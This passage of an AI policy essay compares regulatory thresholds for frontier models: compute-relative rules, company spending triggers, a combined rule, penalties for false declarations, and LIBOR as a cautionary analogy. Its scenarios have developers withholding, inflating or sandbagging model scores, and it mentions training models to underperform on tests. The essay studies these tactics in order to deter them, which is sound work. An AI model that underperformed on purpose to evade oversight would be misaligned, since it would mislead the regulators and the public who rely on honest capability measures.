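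### Comparing training runs instead of scores

A regulator could avoid capability tests by defining the frontier as the largest training run, as Kumar and Manning do in their frontier-connected threshold. They forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover a median of 81 models by the end of 2028.

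Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result by projecting investment, chip prices and the length of training runs. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, but only 11 new models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Both 2030 figures are very uncertain, ranging across scenarios from 61 to 528 for the fixed threshold and from 3 to 56 for the relative one. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold of a tenth equals a lag of about 18 months.

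Undisclosed compute affects the two kinds of threshold differently. With a fixed threshold, a company that hides a training run escapes its own duties and changes nobody else's. With a relative threshold, it changes everyone's. Suppose the four developers' largest runs took these amounts:

| Developer | Training operations |
|---|---|
| A | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| B | 10²⁶ |
| C | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| D | 2 × 10²⁵ |

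The threshold is 6 × 10²⁵, which covers A and B. If A hides its run, B's becomes the largest known run, and the threshold drops by a factor of six to 10²⁵, which covers even D. The drop is this large because developers can differ far more in compute than in capability.

The same problem arises when outsiders know about a run but not its size. If they can estimate A's run only to within a factor of three either way, the threshold lies between 2 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶. The rule covers all four developers at the lower end and only A at the upper end.

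Guesses about training compute are common. Epoch AI lists Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵, but labels both figures low-precision because it inferred them from benchmark scores. A rule that relied on such estimates would be measuring capability indirectly, so a sandbagged benchmark score could also lower the estimated compute.

Companies can also understate a run without hiding it. The Frontier Model Forum has recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that this would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. For example, a developer whose run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of them on abandoned branches, could report 9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the American threshold.

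### Covering companies instead of models

All these designs depend on a fact about some model that a developer may want to hide. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a trigger based on company spending instead. Its sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

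Suppose developers A, B, C and D spend $12 billion, $8 billion, $3 billion and $600 million a year, respectively. The law covers A, B and C, and A remains covered even if it withholds, inflates or sandbags its results. A could escape only by hiding billions of dollars of spending from its accountants and investors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that much of the risk comes from what a company does rather than from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine individually harmless models into a dangerous system. A law aimed at individual models would miss these risks. They compare AI companies with banks, where one careless decision can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, whereas medicines, which the law regulates product by product, rarely change after they leave the factory.

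They also think that compute triggers will get harder to apply. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, and how to treat models that keep learning while people use them. A company trigger avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

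They point out that if a law applies only when a model shows dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for them. This is particularly relevant to a frontier-relative rule. If the rule depends on test scores, a leading developer has a reason not to test its best model, or to test it badly. A company that already has duties because of its spending has much less to lose from finding out what its model can do.

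A company could try to evade the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks, for example by treating banks under common control as one, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for the definition of research spending, since companies have a lot of freedom in deciding which costs to call research. For instance, DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for training its V3 model left out all the earlier research and experiments.

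A bigger problem is that dangerous models may come from small companies. Developer D spends only $600 million but could get close to the leaders by distilling their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier, though they think the largest developers would still need rules of their own. Bank regulation has had a similar problem. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically came under the strictest federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed five years later.

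The Institute for Law and AI prefers compute thresholds to company thresholds for now, because it thinks the special risks of advanced models come from the models and not from their creators. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* replies that compute is a cost, so developers will try to use less of it even without a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise, a law that applies to a whole company once it has trained a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations or at least $100 million of compute. That would cover the company's other activities but bring back some of the problems of measuring compute.

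A spending trigger seems the best choice for duties such as audits, security and regular reporting. But a rule still needs a score that measures the frontier if it exempts models no better than those already available, or limits how far a developer may go beyond the best existing model.

### A combined rule

When a rule needs scores, several of these designs work better together. For example, such a rule could count declared models from the end of training, set the line three points below the second-best developer's score but never below 151, and cover any model trained with more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations regardless of its score.

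If A declares its model that scores 160 but doesn't release it to customers, the line is 152 and the rule covers A and B. The result is the same if A claims a score of 170. If A's model tests at 146, the second-highest score drops to 150, but the line can't go below 151. The rule then covers B but not C, and still covers A because of the compute threshold.

The remaining gap is a model that A never declares. The rule would still treat B and C correctly, but it would miss A's best model. No formula can fix this, so A needs a reason to declare the model.

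### The penalty that makes honesty pay

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people who weigh costs and benefits break a law when the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Applied to a false declaration, honesty pays if

*p* × *P* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *P* the penalty and *G* the gain from hiding.

By the earlier estimate, A gains $12 million a quarter from its own avoided duties and C's added costs. A loses few sales by sandbagging, so a year of false declarations gains it about $48 million. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed $240 million to deter A.

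California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so four false quarterly declarations would cost A at most $4 million even if the state caught every one. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, which is enough to deter lying if the chance of detection is above 8 percent. If honesty meant keeping a model off the market for two months, at a cost of $100 million a month, the gain from lying would be at least $200 million and the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion.

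The chance of detection is the most uncertain of these numbers. Lawmakers choose the penalty, and an accountant can roughly estimate the gain, but nobody can count the lies that went undetected. In the first example, a penalty of $96 million is enough if the chance of detection is 50 percent, but it has to be $960 million if the chance is 5 percent.

False accusations raise the required penalty further. In the British auditing game, testers suspected honest models as well as sandbagging ones. If an honest developer has a chance *q* of being punished anyway, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *P* > *G*. With *p* at 20 percent and *q* at 5 percent, the penalty needed in the first example rises from $240 million to $320 million. If *q* is as high as *p*, no penalty deters dishonesty, because honest developers are as likely to be punished as dishonest ones.

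It is therefore better to raise the chance of detection than to keep raising the fine. Filed hashes and audited computing records would help. The AI Futures Project suggests having AI auditors read all of a company's AI research for signs that it trained a model to underperform. Rewards for informants could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and 10 percent of $240 million would be $24 million.

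Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards will want to be sure they aren't signing something false. But they warn that employees might still deceive their leadership, and that a company can drift into reporting misleading numbers without anyone deciding to lie.

### What happened to LIBOR

Regulators learned from LIBOR, slowly and at great expense, how risky it is to rely on declarations from interested parties. LIBOR was an average of the interest rates at which large banks in London said they could borrow from one another. Mortgages, company loans and derivatives worldwide used it. The Wheatley Review, a 2012 British government inquiry, estimated that contracts linked to LIBOR had a face value of at least $300 trillion.

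Each bank's submission was mostly an estimate, and became more so as banks lent to each other less. Banks also had reasons to distort it. Traders whose bets depended on LIBOR asked colleagues to submit a slightly higher or lower number. During the financial crisis, some banks submitted low rates because a high one would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them.

LIBOR had a safeguard similar to using the second-highest score. With a panel of 16 banks, the administrator threw out the four highest and four lowest submissions and averaged the other eight. Suppose the 16 honest rates run from 3.00 to 3.15 percent in steps of 0.01. The middle eight average 3.075. If the bank that should report 3.11 reports 2.90 instead, the administrator still throws out its number, but 3.03 moves into the middle group and the average drops to 3.065. On a $10 billion position, that change is worth $250,000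 over three months.

Throwing out extreme LIBOR submissions limited what one bank could do, but banks could still move the rate, especially when several acted together. Reporting 3.02 would have had exactly the same effect as reporting 2.90 and looked much less suspicious. *The LIBOR Manipulation Scandal The Wheatley Review A Band Aid (2024)* treats the bunching of submissions around the fourth-lowest as evidence of manipulation.

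In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. The Wheatley Review (2012) then recommended making LIBOR submissions a regulated activity, with stronger sanctions and a new administrator. Banks would also have to support their submissions with real transactions, according to the Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published*. Mondaq reports that the review recommended reforming LIBOR because so many contracts relied on it that replacing it seemed too dangerous.

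Reform failed to save LIBOR because there were too few transactions to check the banks' submissions against. In 2017 the British regulator revealed that for one combination of currency and loan period, about a dozen banks had submitted rates every day of the previous year but had made only fifteen relevant transactions between them. Most LIBOR rates ended after 2021, and the main dollar ones in June 2023. The American replacement, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans worth more than a trillion dollars a day, so a bank can't change it just by submitting a different estimate.

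Punishing individuals was difficult too. A British court sent the trader Tom Hayes to prison in 2015, but the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction ten years later. It held that the judge had wrongly told the jury that a submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be honest. Because it is hard to prove that an estimate is a lie, developers should have to declare facts rather than their opinion of how capable a model is. They should declare facts such as which models exist, when training ended and what each model scored in a fixed test.

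Under a "committed" LIBOR, proposed in a submission to the Wheatley Review, a bank that borrowed or lent outside its declared range would have paid a penalty unless it could justify the transaction. An equivalent rule for AI would hold a developer to its declared score, without anyone having to prove intent. If A declares 146 and customers later get 160 out of the same model, A would owe the duties it avoided, with a surcharge, and would repay C for its unnecessary audit. The rule would need an allowance for honest surprises, since better ways of using a model often appear after its release.

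### The designs side by side

The correct result is that A and B have to comply and C and D don't. Each cell gives the line and the developers covered. "A (old)" means the rule covers only the model A sells, not its best one.

| Design | A withholds | A inflates | A sandbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score minus 8 | 147: A (old), B, C | 162: A | 147: B, C |
| The same, with the line kept between 151 and 154 | 151: B | 154: A, B | 151: B |
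| Frontier that never falls | 152: B, if A had released the model before; otherwise 147: A (old), B, C | 162: A, until the error is corrected | 147: B, C |
| Second-highest score minus 3 | 147: A (old), B, C | 152: A, B | 147: B, C |
| Best model of seven months ago | 152: B; C may be caught seven months later | 152: A, B; seven months to check the claim | 152: B; C may be caught seven months later |
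| Counting from the end of training | 152: A, B, if A declares the model; otherwise 147: A (old), B, C | 162: A | 147: B, C |
| The same, with an upper estimate for A if it refuses access | 152: A, B, if A admits that the model exists | 162: A | 147: B, C |
| A tenth of the largest training run | 10²⁵ operations: A (old), B, C, D, if A hides the run | 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations: A, if it reports a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ operations: A, B |
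| Research spending above $1 billion | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Combined rule | 152: A, B, if A declares the model; otherwise 151: B | 152: A, B | 151: B, plus A through its training compute |
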